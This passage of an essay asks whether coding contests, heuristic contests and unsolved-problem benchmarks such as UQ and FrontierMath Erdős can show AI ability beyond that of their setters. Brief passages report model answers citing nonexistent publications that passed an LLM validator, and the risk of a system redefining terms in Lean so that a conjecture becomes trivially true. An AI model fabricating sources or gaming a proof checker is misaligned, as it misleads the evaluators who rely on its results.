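It is unclear how often setters work backwards from a solution. Diks, Kubica and Stencel (2007) explain that in the Polish olympiad, a task idea at first only has to define the problem to be solved, and analysis comes later. A setter who starts with only a question has to work from question to solution, as contestants do, but with more time. *Creating Informatics Olympiad Tasks* (2008) describes a range of ways to find an original idea, some creative or ad hoc and some methodical, followed by further work to make the idea fit for a contest. Mitrichev (2014) recommends the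 problems from a Codeforces round about problem-setting to anyone looking for inspiration, because each statement explains how to come up with problems of its own type. An outsider who sees only the finished problem usually can't tell whether its author started from the question or the solution.

### The committee that could not solve problem 6

That same 1988 problem is the best-known case of contestants outdoing a committee. Arthur Engel tells the story in *Problem-Solving Strategies* (1998). None of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve it, although two, George and Esther Szekeres, were famous problem solvers. The committee sent it to four of the country's most renowned number theorists, who worked on it for six hours and also failed. The committee then submitted it to the jury with two asterisks, a warning that it might be too hard to pose. After a long discussion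 the jury used it anyway, and eleven students gave perfect solutions.

Records from the time support parts of this. In the IMO Register's *1988 report*, written that September, the leader of the British team calls the problem "extremely difficult" and says it came from West Germany. His six students scored 6 points out of a possible 42 on it. The West Germans scored 2, although their country had proposed it, and the winning Soviet team scored 17. He also mentions that a committee had "starred" some of the shortlisted problems, but he doesn't explain the stars or say that anyone had failed to solve a problem. The claim that the committee and the number theorists failed therefore rests on Engel's word alone, given ten years after the event, though there is no particular reason to doubt him.

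If he is right, the students did better with less time. They had four and a half hours for three problems, while the number theorists had six hours for one. The team sizes in the IMO Register's results add up to 268 contestants, so the eleven who solved the problem were about 4% of the total. If each of the ten experts had also had a 4% chance, all ten would have failed about two times in three. Ten failures are therefore what one would expect from people no better and no worse at this problem than the average contestant, who was already very good, and they don't show that schoolchildren outclassed professors. The relevant comparison is between the ten experts and the best eleven of 268 contestants, who could be identified only after the contest.

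Even so, eleven people solved a problem that the selection committee reportedly could not. This counts against the second step of the argument for a setters' ceiling, that a committee drops any problem none of its members can solve. The Australians could keep this one because it came from elsewhere, by way of West Germany, presumably with a proof they could check. (Numericana's *Mathematical Questions Designed to Baffle* (2017), a page on a personal website, names the proposer as Stephan Beck.) A defender can repair the argument by counting the proposer as a member of the committee. The ceiling is then the ability of whoever first had the proof, and the contest can show ability above that of everyone else who helped choose the problem.

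The 1988 problem also weakens the suggestion that contestants only recombine techniques they have practised. It was the first olympiad problem to call for the method now known as Vieta jumping. Number theorists had used the method on another equation as early as 1879, but students could not have practised it on old olympiad papers. One of the eleven, Emanouil Atanassov of Bulgaria, solved the problem in a paragraph and received the competition's only special prize. His mark was 7 out of 7, the same as the other ten, so the jury could tell that his solution was better only by reading it.

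### Solutions better than the reference

Nobody normally reads the solutions in a programming contest, and the automatic judge can fail to detect an improvement. Diks and colleagues say that tests should distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and different classes of solutions from each other. But setters can only plan for the classes they have thought of. A program from a faster class than the reference solution gets the same full marks as a copy of the reference solution.

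A textbook problem shows how this would happen. Given a list of numbers, find the length of the longest rising sequence that you can get by crossing some of them out. The obvious program takes each number in turn and looks back at all the earlier ones to see which sequences it could extend. For *n* numbers that takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. The faster method works like this:

1. For every length, remember the smallest number on which a rising sequence of that length can end.
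2. These remembered numbers are always in rising order, so when a new number arrives, find its place among them by repeatedly halving the range.
3. Let the new number replace the first remembered number that is not smaller than it. If there is none, add it to the end.
4. After the last number, count how many remembered numbers there are.

For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the four remembered numbers at the end are 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the answer is four, as in 3, 4, 5, 9. The work grows like *n* log *n* because each number takes only a few halvings.

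Suppose that the setters knew only the slow method and allowed lists of up to 5,000 numbers. Their reference solution would make about 12.5 million comparisons and the better program at most about 65,000. Both would finish in a fraction of a second, and the judge would accept both. With a million numbers, the counts would be about 500 billion and 20 million, and the difference in running time would be obvious. But the setters would not include that test, because their own program would take too long to compute the expected answer, so the results would not show the contestant's advantage.

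Real setters know this trick. Well-documented cases of a contestant beating the reference in this way during a contest seem to be scarce, probably in part because the judge doesn't detect them. The nearest examples are weaker. In a solution posted on USACO Guide, a training site for competitive programmers, the writer calls the editorial's approach "terrible" and claims a running time proportional to *N* times *K*, two measures of the input size. The writer adds "(proof?)" after the claim, which leaves the matter open. Another problem author once had an idea rejected because it had already appeared on an old shortlist, with an intended solution that took time proportional to *N*⁴, if the author remembered correctly. The author later found an *N*² solution in a paper. For *N* = 100, that reduces a hundred million steps to ten thousand. A setter's solution can therefore be far from the best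 one, though in this case the better one came from researchers and not from a contestant.

Some claims of this kind are wrong. One Codeforces user advertised a "super-solution" to a problem as faster than the setters' own, but one of the setters replied that their main solution was exactly the same.

In the best-attested case, contestants passed with algorithms that scaled worse than the reference solution. Mitrichev reports that in the Codeforces round about inventing problems, the reference solution to the hardest problem ran in time O((*n* log *n*)<sup>1.5</sup>), while most if not all of the accepted solutions ran in O(*n*²). The O-notation describes how running time grows with the input size *n* and ignores constant factors. Mitrichev explains that the expected algorithm was so complicated, and its constant factor so large, that a simple, well-written program could beat it.

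The simple program can win because a processor can often handle 64 zeros or ones in a single operation. For *n* = 200,000, the reference formula gives about 6.6 billion steps before any hidden constant, and the contestants' formula gives 40 billion. If the problem allows this shortcut, the 40 billion steps shrink to about 625 million operations, about a tenth of the reference's count. The reference would win again for large enough inputs, but no test in the contest needs to be that large. Whether the contestants' solution was "better" depends on whether one cares about growth rate or running time, but the setters probably learned something from it either way.

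Setters sometimes allow for a contestant finding something they missed. In one Codeforces problem, the program had to report a number with a certain property if one existed. If the contestant's program found such a number and the jury's did not, the checker tested the number and, if it was valid, reported a failure on the jury's side. The contest could therefore detect that a contestant had outdone the reference solution, but this counted as a bug for the setters to fix and earned the contestant no extra points.

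### Problems that no human contestant solved

AI companies prefer to cite another kind of evidence, the problems that machines solved and no human contestant did. These were problem C in Baku and problems C and E at AtCoder's 2026 final. Lin and Cheng point out that the best AI and human solutions from Baku, taken together, would have solved all twelve problems, and they see this as a sign that AI can make "unique, novel contributions" alongside human experts. But the committee had already solved all twelve. The results on these problems show that the machines did better than the contestants in the time available.

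Whether they also did better than anyone on the committee depends on what happened in testing. If several testers solved problem C from its statement in an afternoon, then Gemini matched them, but faster. If every tester gave up and only the author had a solution, problem C would be a case like the one in 1988. It would be more convincing in one respect, because Gemini was a single entrant that Google had named in advance, not one picked out afterwards from hundreds. Committees could settle this by publishing which testers solved each problem without help and how long they took.

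The fourth sense would be even easier to check. Google has published Gemini's programs, so anyone with the reference solution to problem C could run it and Gemini's solution on larger and larger networks of ducts and see which slows down first. Until someone does, we know that Gemini's solution is correct but not whether it is better or worse than the setters' own.

### What is left after the defenders' reply

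People who think the setters' ability limits a contest can accept all of these cases and still argue that the scores don't show how far anyone has surpassed the setters. Eleven students solved a problem that ten experts could not, and each scored 7 points. They would have received the same score whether they were slightly better than the experts or far better.

The reply works against the argument from speed, though for an unexpected reason. Speed is easy to measure, at least when both sides have comparable computing resources, and it eventually widens the range of problems a machine can solve, because people don't have unlimited time. A machine a thousand times as fast as a person could do in five hours what takes the person about two and a half working years. Consistent with this, The Decoder reports Psyho as saying that OpenAI's system is past the stage where it either solves a problem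 quickly or is completely helpless. Problem D at AtCoder was an example. But contest problems are meant to take hours, so they can't show whether a thousandfold advantage would last on a problem that takes a person years.

The reply is weakest when a solution beats the reference solution. The advantage then has a definite size, such as *n* log *n* against *n*², and the setters can confirm it by running both programs. But good examples are rare. The contest score also doesn't record the advantage, so someone has to look at the program after the contest, as the jury did with Atanassov's paragraph.

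It is still true that members of the committee have been outdone. But this doesn't refute the claim that a contest can show no more ability than its setters have, because the claim's defenders now have to count the author of each problem among the setters.

The defenders' modest claim, that a full score never proves that the entrant can solve something the committee can't, is false if the author worked backwards from an idea that nobody on the committee, including the author, could have found from the problem statement. A contestant who solves that problem has done what none of them could do, even though the setters had the answer all along. The third step of the argument, that a contest contains only problems people have solved, obscures this by using "solved" for both having a solution and finding one.

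Proving that a given problem is of this kind is harder. The author already knows the answer, so only colleagues who haven't seen the solution can test the problem. If they all fail, as Engel says they did in 1988, that is good evidence that the problem was beyond what the committee could solve without the author's help. It doesn't show how far beyond, because ten experts who fail after six hours might have needed only one more hour, or several more years.

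## The view that tasks should have no known best answer

A packing problem does not need a reference solution, unlike the exact problems at the ICPC. Suppose a program has to fit a set of polyominoes, which are shapes made of unit cells joined edge to edge like Tetris pieces, into as small a rectangle as it can. Nobody needs to know the smallest possible rectangle, because a checker can score a packing without it. The checker confirms that no pieces overlap or stick out, then divides the area of the pieces by the area of the rectangle to get a density. Mang and colleagues report that on one such problem in FrontierCS, a human expert's program reached a density of 87% and GPT-5's reached 47%.

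In an open-ended task like this one, the setter supplies a checker and a scoring rule but no best answer. The argument that the setters' ability limits the test fails here at its second step, because the committee has no reason to drop a problem that none of its members can solve perfectly. If a contestant's program reached 90%, the checker would confirm that it had beaten the expert's program, even if none of the setters could see how.

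Many of these tasks are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALE-Bench* that scores on such tasks can keep rising, and so stay informative, after AI systems have passed the best people. Whether that is true depends on how raw results are converted into scores.

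### How a result becomes a score

AtCoder holds ten to eighteen heuristic contests a year, each with one new problem and around 1,000 participants. Some last about four hours and others a week or two. In one contest, participants wrote a program that took a long list of deliveries on a map, chose a fixed number of them, and planned a route that picked up each chosen parcel before dropping it off. The score was the length of the route, so lower was better. AtCoder ran each program on inputs the participants had not seen, with a limit of two seconds per input.

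A route length means nothing outside its own problem. ALE-Bench, which the Japanese start-up Sakana AI built with AtCoder from 40 of these contests, therefore works from ranks. It looks up where a program would have finished among the original contestants and converts that place into a "performance" value, which is roughly the rating of a contestant who typically finishes there. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank on problem *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the conversion for that problem, the overall score is the average

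$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} p_i(r_i)$$

Performance values usually lie between 0 and 3500. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, which is now long out of date, averaged 1044 across 40 results with one answer per problem, below the human average of 1260. AtCoder's ordinary rating put o3 at 1456 on the same results, above the human average of 1414. A single exceptional result can inflate that rating, which is partly why Imajuku and colleagues recommend the average performance for AI systems.

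Neither number reflects the margin of victory. A program that beats the best human by 1% ranks first and gets the same performance value as one that wins by 50%. So raw scores can keep rising, but the common scale doesn't measure improvement beyond the best human in each contest.

FrontierCS compares each result with two others, one from a trivial program and one from an expert's. For many of its problems the rule is

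$$\text{score} = 100\cdot\text{clamp}\left(\frac{v - v_{\text{base}}}{v_{\text{ref}} - v_{\text{base}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where *v* is the value that the submitted program achieves, *v*<sub>base</sub> is the trivial program's value and *v*<sub>ref</sub> is the expert's. The clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A program that matches the expert's gets 100, and so does one that beats it.

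One of the FrontierCS problems shows how much this can hide. The judge holds a secret ordering of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The program proposes sequences, and the judge replies each time with the number of positions that match. A naive strategy needs about 10,000 questions and the experts' about 6,000. A program that needed only 2,000 would score 100, the same as the experts. There may be plenty of room for improvement, too. Each reply is one of 1,001 numbers and there are 1000! possible orderings, so a strategy that always succeeds needs at least

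$$\frac{\log 1000!}{\log 1001} \approx 856$$

questions in the worst case. Nobody has to have found a strategy close to that bound, but the score can't distinguish any two programs that use fewer than 6,000 questions. For this problem, the best solution the setters had is the maximum score, which is a more literal setters' ceiling than anything at the ICPC.

At least this ceiling is easy to raise. Mang and colleagues say they can replace a reference solution once models approach it, without needing the optimum. For a task adapted from IOI 2025, they took the reference from a program submitted to the olympiad. For packing squares, they give the human benchmark 95 points and reserve the last five for better solutions.

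The first version of FrontierCS, from December 2025, had 156 problems, 107 from contests and the rest from computer science research. Human experts scored 95.41 on the contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37 with one attempt and 52.06 with the best of five. Mang and colleagues expanded the set to 240 problems in the 2026 version and still found the strongest models far behind.

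That gap is smaller than it looks. The experts' programs define the scale, so their score is close to 100 by construction. The reviewers also accepted a contest problem only if the expert's solution was well ahead of the best model's, which built a gap into the test. In the December tests, the models could not run their code. On the polyomino problem, GPT-5's working programs scored between 20 and 70. When Mang and colleagues added one sentence advising it to store the board as a two-dimensional array, nearly 80% of its attempts scored between 80 and 85. AI systems in live contests can run their code and have hours to improve it, and their results have been very different.

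### AI systems in the heuristic contests

OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's heuristic final in July 2025, a year before it entered the algorithm final. The contest had one problem and lasted ten hours, and the model worked without human help. It led for most of the day, but Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%.

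The first AI win came on 14 December 2025 in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Sakana AI reports that its system, ALE-Agent, finished ahead of 804 human participants. In the problem, bottom-level machines produce apples, and machines at each higher level produce machines of the level below. There are ten kinds of machine, each with four levels. A program may upgrade one machine per turn for 500 turns, and upgrade costs vary widely. The goal is to finish with as many apples as possible.

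Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, competes under the name itigo and ranks 24th in the world in these contests. His slides explaining the problem, *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), list several solutions and the place each would have taken. A simple greedy program, which always buys what looks best at the moment, would have come 680th. Simulated annealing would have come 46th. This method makes random changes to a plan and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. The best solution on his list would have come fifth.

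So several entrants in an official contest scored higher than the best solution its setter published, which would have been impossible in an exact contest. The setters might have been able to do better, since Nochide may have chosen the solutions in his slides to teach techniques. Sakana AI also notes that Yoichi Iwata, who runs these contests for AtCoder, tries the problems beforehand and sometimes scores higher than the eventual winner. But the scoring allowed contestants to beat either of them.

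Sakana AI also says the agent discovered "a novel algorithm that outperformed the problem setters' intended solution". Statements from Nochide and Iwata on its page support much of this. Iwata says the setters expected programs to evaluate many overall investment plans quickly and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent instead refined a plan while occasionally discarding and rebuilding large parts of it. It also gave machines that were not yet running a "virtual power", as if they were already useful. Nochide says he had not anticipated the annealing method, and Iwata says it went beyond what the author expected.

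Their praise has limits. Iwata says that yosupo, the human runner-up, also used large changes to the plan, so a person found part of the agent's unexpected method in the same four hours. Nochide had thought a high score required a kind of experimental insight that language models usually lack. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs, and he thinks humans were still better at the greedy part. According to the Russian news site CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent had placed only between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. Sakana AI puts the agent's rating at 2592, which would be 66th among active users.

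Most of the 804 were also much weaker than the field at the World Tour Finals. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists the 12 people who qualified for the July 2026 final, rated from 2904 to 3332. One of them, nikaj, gave his goal as "Not letting AI win". Dębiak, the 2025 champion, is not on the list. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), anyone who came first and beat OpenAI's system would receive an extra 600,000 yen.

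OpenAI's system came first. Understanding AI reports that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to favour humans, and quotes Dębiak as saying that the system "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. His guess is more useful than a ratio of points, because the time a person needs to reach a score means much the same thing in every contest. An organiser could measure this time by letting the finalists continue after the contest ends.

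### A thousandth off a packing record

Published records give open-ended tasks an even stronger standard, since the score to beat may represent years of work by many people. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to beat such records by machine. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and an automatic scorer selects which versions to keep. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. Its results include slightly better bounds for the Erdős minimum overlap problem and for several packing problems. The people who set these tasks didn't have the answers, so the tasks aren't limited by the setters' ability.

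*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) shows one of AlphaEvolve's packings, in which 11 hexagons of side 1 fit into a hexagon of side 3.931. Suppose that another system now reaches 3.930. How much better is it? The FrontierCS rule for packing squares works here as well. If *s* is the old record and a new packing has side *L* < *s*, the score is

$$95 + 5\cdot\min\left(1,\; 1.1\cdot\frac{s-L}{s-\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

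Eleven unit hexagons cannot fit in a hexagon with a side shorter than √11, or about 3.317, because a hexagon of that size has the same area as all 11 together. The new system has closed 0.001 of the 0.614 gap to that limit, so it scores 95.009. The same packing would take first place on a list of world records.

Neither result is much evidence of ability. The new system may have found an arrangement that nobody had thought of, or it may have adjusted the pieces of the old one until no slack remained, which is a routine calculation. A difference in the third decimal place can even be an error. AlphaEvolve's search minimised the side length plus the total area of any overlaps. If the corner of one hexagon pushes a thousandth of a unit into the edge of another, the overlap adds less than two millionths to the score, so a slightly illegal packing can score better than a legal one. Anyone claiming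 a record therefore has to check separately that the pieces don't overlap at all.

Even a genuine improvement is hard to interpret when the optimum is unknown. If the best possible side is 3.930, no one can improve on the new system's result, but if it is 3.900, the system has gained about 3% of what was available. Scores on any bounded task must flatten eventually, and it is difficult to tell from the scores alone whether systems have stopped improving or the task leaves no room for improvement. On the polyomino problem, the expert's 87% can be improved by at most 13 percentage points, and probably less because awkward shapes leave gaps.

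Defenders of open-ended tasks can answer that setters don't have to keep using the same case. Mang and colleagues require every contest-based task to come with a generator that produces new cases, and they can make these larger or tighten the time limit. A program that uses a better method should keep its lead on thousands of new cases, but one that only polished a single arrangement will lose it. This reply works well for contests and benchmarks, where a program has to handle new inputs. It helps less with a single famous record, where someone has to examine the arrangement or the program that found it.

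### Programs that play each other

A setter can also leave the standard to the contestants. *CodeClash* (2025) describes a tournament in which each player is a language model with tools for editing code. Each round has two phases:

1. The models edit their own programs, with a fixed number of turns to do it in.
2. The programs compete in an arena, for example by trying to eliminate each other or to collect the most resources, and the arena declares a winner or a tie.

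A model can't see its opponents' code. It keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote in its own files, so it has to take useful notes as well as write good code.

The setter of such a tournament needs the rules of a game and a program to enforce them, but doesn't need to play well. Chess programs, for example, have been stronger than any person for many years, and people still rank them by playing them against each other, which doesn't require anyone to know the best move.

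But a match measures only relative strength. If both programs improve by 300 rating points, the expected result stays the same, and the tournament shows no progress. Organisers can correct for this by keeping old programs as fixed opponents, although a new program that beats all of them every time has again reached the maximum score. Results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so no single number describes how good each program is. Some games are also too simple for the purpose. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however capable either of them is at other tasks.

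### What computation can buy

On an open-ended task, almost any extra effort can earn a few more points, so a high score may reflect a large budget. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models during the four-hour contest it won, at a total cost of about $1,300. Nochide called this amount of trial and error, combined with the models' reasoning, an advantage humans do not have.

The money helped less than it might seem, because AtCoder gives every submitted program the same few seconds per input. A contestant can use extra computation to design a program but not to run it. Packing records have no such limit, so a search for one good arrangement can continue for as long as someone pays for it. A heuristic contest is therefore better evidence than a packing record.

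More computation doesn't always help, either. On the FrontierCS contest problems, GPT-5 scored 15.3 at medium reasoning effort and 12.6 at high. Giving the models five separate attempts worked better, raising their best scores by 6 to 23 points. The 2026 version adds that existing agent frameworks are brittle on these problems because they overfit.

People can also raise their scores by spending more time, as Dębiak's estimate of a few more days implies. The sensible remedy is to publish scores at several budgets. If one system needs $10 to reach the same score that another reaches with $1,000, the difference in cost is better evidence of ability than either score. Sakana AI's account of its win includes a cost, but OpenAI does not seem to have made one public for its win in July 2026.

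### What the setter still decides

Even when a task has no known best answer, the setter still chooses the question. Mang and colleagues complain that the same few authors write the AtCoder heuristic problems, which limits their variety. The choice of problems can change which model scores higher. In the first version of FrontierCS, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.5 on the contest problems, but Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead on the research problems.

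The setter also decides what earns points. In his slides, Mang describes a task in which a program searches millions of stored vectors for the one nearest to a query. The program must be right at least 80% of the time, and beyond that only speed counts. A program that is right 99% of the time loses to a slightly faster one that is right only 80% of the time. That ranking would be absurd for some uses, but the scores don't reflect this.

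These choices restrict the kind of ability that a task measures, but not how much of it a contestant can show, unless the scoring rule sets a maximum. Setters seem to have limited control over whether a problem favours people or AI. Nochide expected his problem to be hard for language models, and the organisers of the 2026 final picked a problem to suit people, yet an AI system won both contests.

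## The view that unsolved problems should replace contests

A contest committee drops any problem that none of its members can solve, but some researchers now build tests for AI from such problems. A problem counts as unsolved if nobody is known to have an answer when the test begins. Unlike in an open-ended task, an attempt earns credit only if it settles the question.

Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 adds up to a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the largest of these is smaller. A set of *n* numbers allows 2<sup>*n*</sup> selections, so the numbers cannot all be small if every total is to be different. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The question dates from 1931, when he was 18, and was still open when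 he died in 1996. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has disproved the conjecture, which means that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

The argument that contests are limited by their setters' ability doesn't apply to a result like this, because Erdős never knew a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a model can't reproduce the solution to an open problem from its training data, because the literature doesn't contain a complete one.

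But unsolved problems have no reference solution, so someone has to find another way to mark the answers. Someone also has to show that the problem was hard, since a question can stay unanswered for years if nobody tries it.

### UQ

Nie and colleagues released UQ in August 2025. It consists of 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people ask each other about anything from mathematics to science fiction. The team started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites and cut them down in three steps:

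1. Simple rules removed about 99% of them. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have plenty of views and upvotes by the standards of its site. That left 33,916.
2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and a reasoning model such as o4-mini then judged both the question and the attempt. The judge had to find the question clear, objective and solvable in principle. It also had to put the chance that the attempt was right at 40% or less, and the chance that an expert could solve the question at 70% or less. That left 7,685.
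3. Human reviewers looked at what remained, together with attempts by three stronger models, and chose 500. For many sites they simply took the questions with the most votes.

The team uses a filter made of language models, which it calls a validator, in place of an answer key. An answer has to pass three stages. First, the validator infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. Then it looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic. Finally, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It makes each judgement three times, and a single rejection fails the answer. Answers that pass go to a public website, where experts, and sometimes the people who asked the questions, decide whether they are right.

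Nie and colleagues tested the validator on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without giving it the answer key. The published percentages imply that, with o3 as the judge, the validator accepted about 71 answers, of which 22 were right, and rejected 42 right ones. Even the most precise version, which required two models to agree, was wrong about roughly 60% of the answers it accepted. Its overall accuracy was 85%, lower than the 87% a validator would have scored by rejecting everything, since only about 13% of the answers in the sample were right.

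UQ's best-known figure is the 15% pass rate of OpenAI's o3-pro, the highest of eight models. It means that the validator accepted 75 of o3-pro's 500 answers, not that o3-pro solved 75 problems. By 22 September 2025, people had checked 46 of the 75 and found four correct. If the other 29 were all correct, o3-pro would have solved 6.6% of the set, and if none were, 0.8%. Any correct answers that the validator rejected would raise these figures. Reviewers also find it easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers are probably more common among the 46 they had checked than among the 29 they hadn't.

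Across all eight models, people checked answers to 91 questions and accepted ten. Many of the rejected answers cited publications that don't exist, and the validator didn't detect this. The ranking of the models also changed erratically from one validator to another, so the team ranks them only by answers that people have verified.

That count from September 2025 seems to be the latest published, and there are apparently no UQ scores for 2026 models. UQ depends on volunteer experts continuing to take part.

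### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's September 2026 benchmark does not use volunteers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). For the benchmark, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A proof or disproof of any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

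A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. In the official run it gets one attempt per conjecture. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none, although OpenAI says its winning system at AtCoder was comparable to GPT-5.6.

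Astra's score of two depends partly on its prices. OpenAI had not published them when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software used the rates for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual rates were about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and disallowed Astra's answer to the 1931 problem because it had actually cost $405. At Sol's rates, the same work would have scored three.

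Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and different settings, which raised the total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers in which no two selections have the same total | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
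| 74 | Networks that need infinitely many colours although every finite part is nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in a network that avoids a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

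Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. The number of unsolved problems has since fallen quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

### Hard, neglected or forgotten

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which he had missed, that already solved the problems. This was useful, but it was a literature search.

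A problem may be unsolved because few people have tried it, and this is harder to detect than a solution in a forgotten paper. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed simple changes to well-known techniques. UQ has the same weakness. Some of its questions ask for the title of a science fiction book from half-remembered bits of the plot, and they may be unanswered because nobody wanted to search for long enough. Nie and colleagues admit that some of UQ's questions are unsolved for lack of attention.

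Problem C in Baku, which few teams tried, raised the same doubt on a smaller scale. The fact that a problem is unsolved is evidence that it is hard only if people have tried to solve it, and the evidence is stronger when more people, and more skilled people, have failed.

Defenders can therefore choose problems that people have already tried and failed to solve. Most of Bloom's 68 have received much attention over the past few decades, and he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre before August 2026. Another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks working mathematicians for problems. According to the institute, as quoted by the website Human Progress, the first one that an AI system solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who couldn't prove it then or in several attempts since. Their failure is on record,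 though it is less impressive than a century of failures would be. Brian had rated the problem only "moderately interesting".

The solution to a long-unsolved problem may not contain a big idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had overlooked, and that experts may need a long time to tell the difference. This matters less for the dispute about setters, because a machine that finds a tweak people overlooked for decades has still got past a limit on what people can do.

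### Scores near zero and a list that shrinks

Two solved problems out of 68 are weak evidence for comparing systems. If two equally good systems solve two problems between them, a given one will solve both about a quarter of the time. On the official scores alone, Astra's lead over any one rival could be luck.

The repeated attempts are more convincing. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300, while each of the other four models failed on both. A few problems of the right difficulty, attempted many times, can separate two systems better than 68 problems attempted once. But someone has to find those problems first, and the scores still don't separate the four models at zero.

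The problems aren't fully independent either. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers where different pairs always have different sums. Bloom would be surprised if one insight solved all seven, but it could happen, and a model's score would then rise by about ten percentage points.

Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, it becomes an ordinary exam question, and later models may have seen the answer in training. Epoch AI can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends. No model it had tested by late October had a published cutoff later than June 2026, so all 68 problems still counted for those models. For a model trained after October, at most 51 would remain. Scores are likely to start near zero again, because every attempt to solve those problems so far has failed.

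A problem is still of some use as a test after it has been solved. Epoch AI points out that if a new model fails on a problem that an older one solved, the new model is presumably weaker in mathematics. There are also replacements, since Bloom took only about a tenth of the unsolved problems on his site and UQ has more than 7,000 candidates in reserve. Good ones may become harder to find, though, because these tests depend on people saying openly what they can't solve. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September 2026 that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive effort by AI. In the passage that Willison reproduces, Tao worries that researchers will stop sharing promising directions.

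### Checking an answer that nobody knew

To confirm that no two selections from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same total, a program can add up all 16 selections. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems of this kind, in which the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. A similar benchmark, HorizonMath, has 101.

However, no such program could have settled Erdős's question. The largest member of the set 3, 5, 6, 7 is 7/16 of 2<sup>4</sup>, so his fixed fraction can't be more than 7/16. A better set would lower that limit, but an even smaller fraction might still work. To refute him, Astra had to prove that for any fraction, however small, some suitable set falls below it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the vast majority of open problems also require a general proof and don't fit a format in which a program checks an object.

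Checking programs can also go wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems from its set in July 2026 because the programs for checking them did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It now adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A program that checks proposed solutions also can't establish that a problem has none. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in that set have no solution of the required form, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

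A formal proof in Lean can settle a general statement, and a system can also earn credit by proving that the conjecture is false. But the system might prove something else, for instance by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Epoch AI uses a checker called Comparator, which verifies that the statement and every definition behind it match a trusted copy, then replays the whole proof in a separate environment. A person still has to get the trusted copy right. AI systems translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. Bloom reviewed the translations, but Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to check them when it announced the benchmark.

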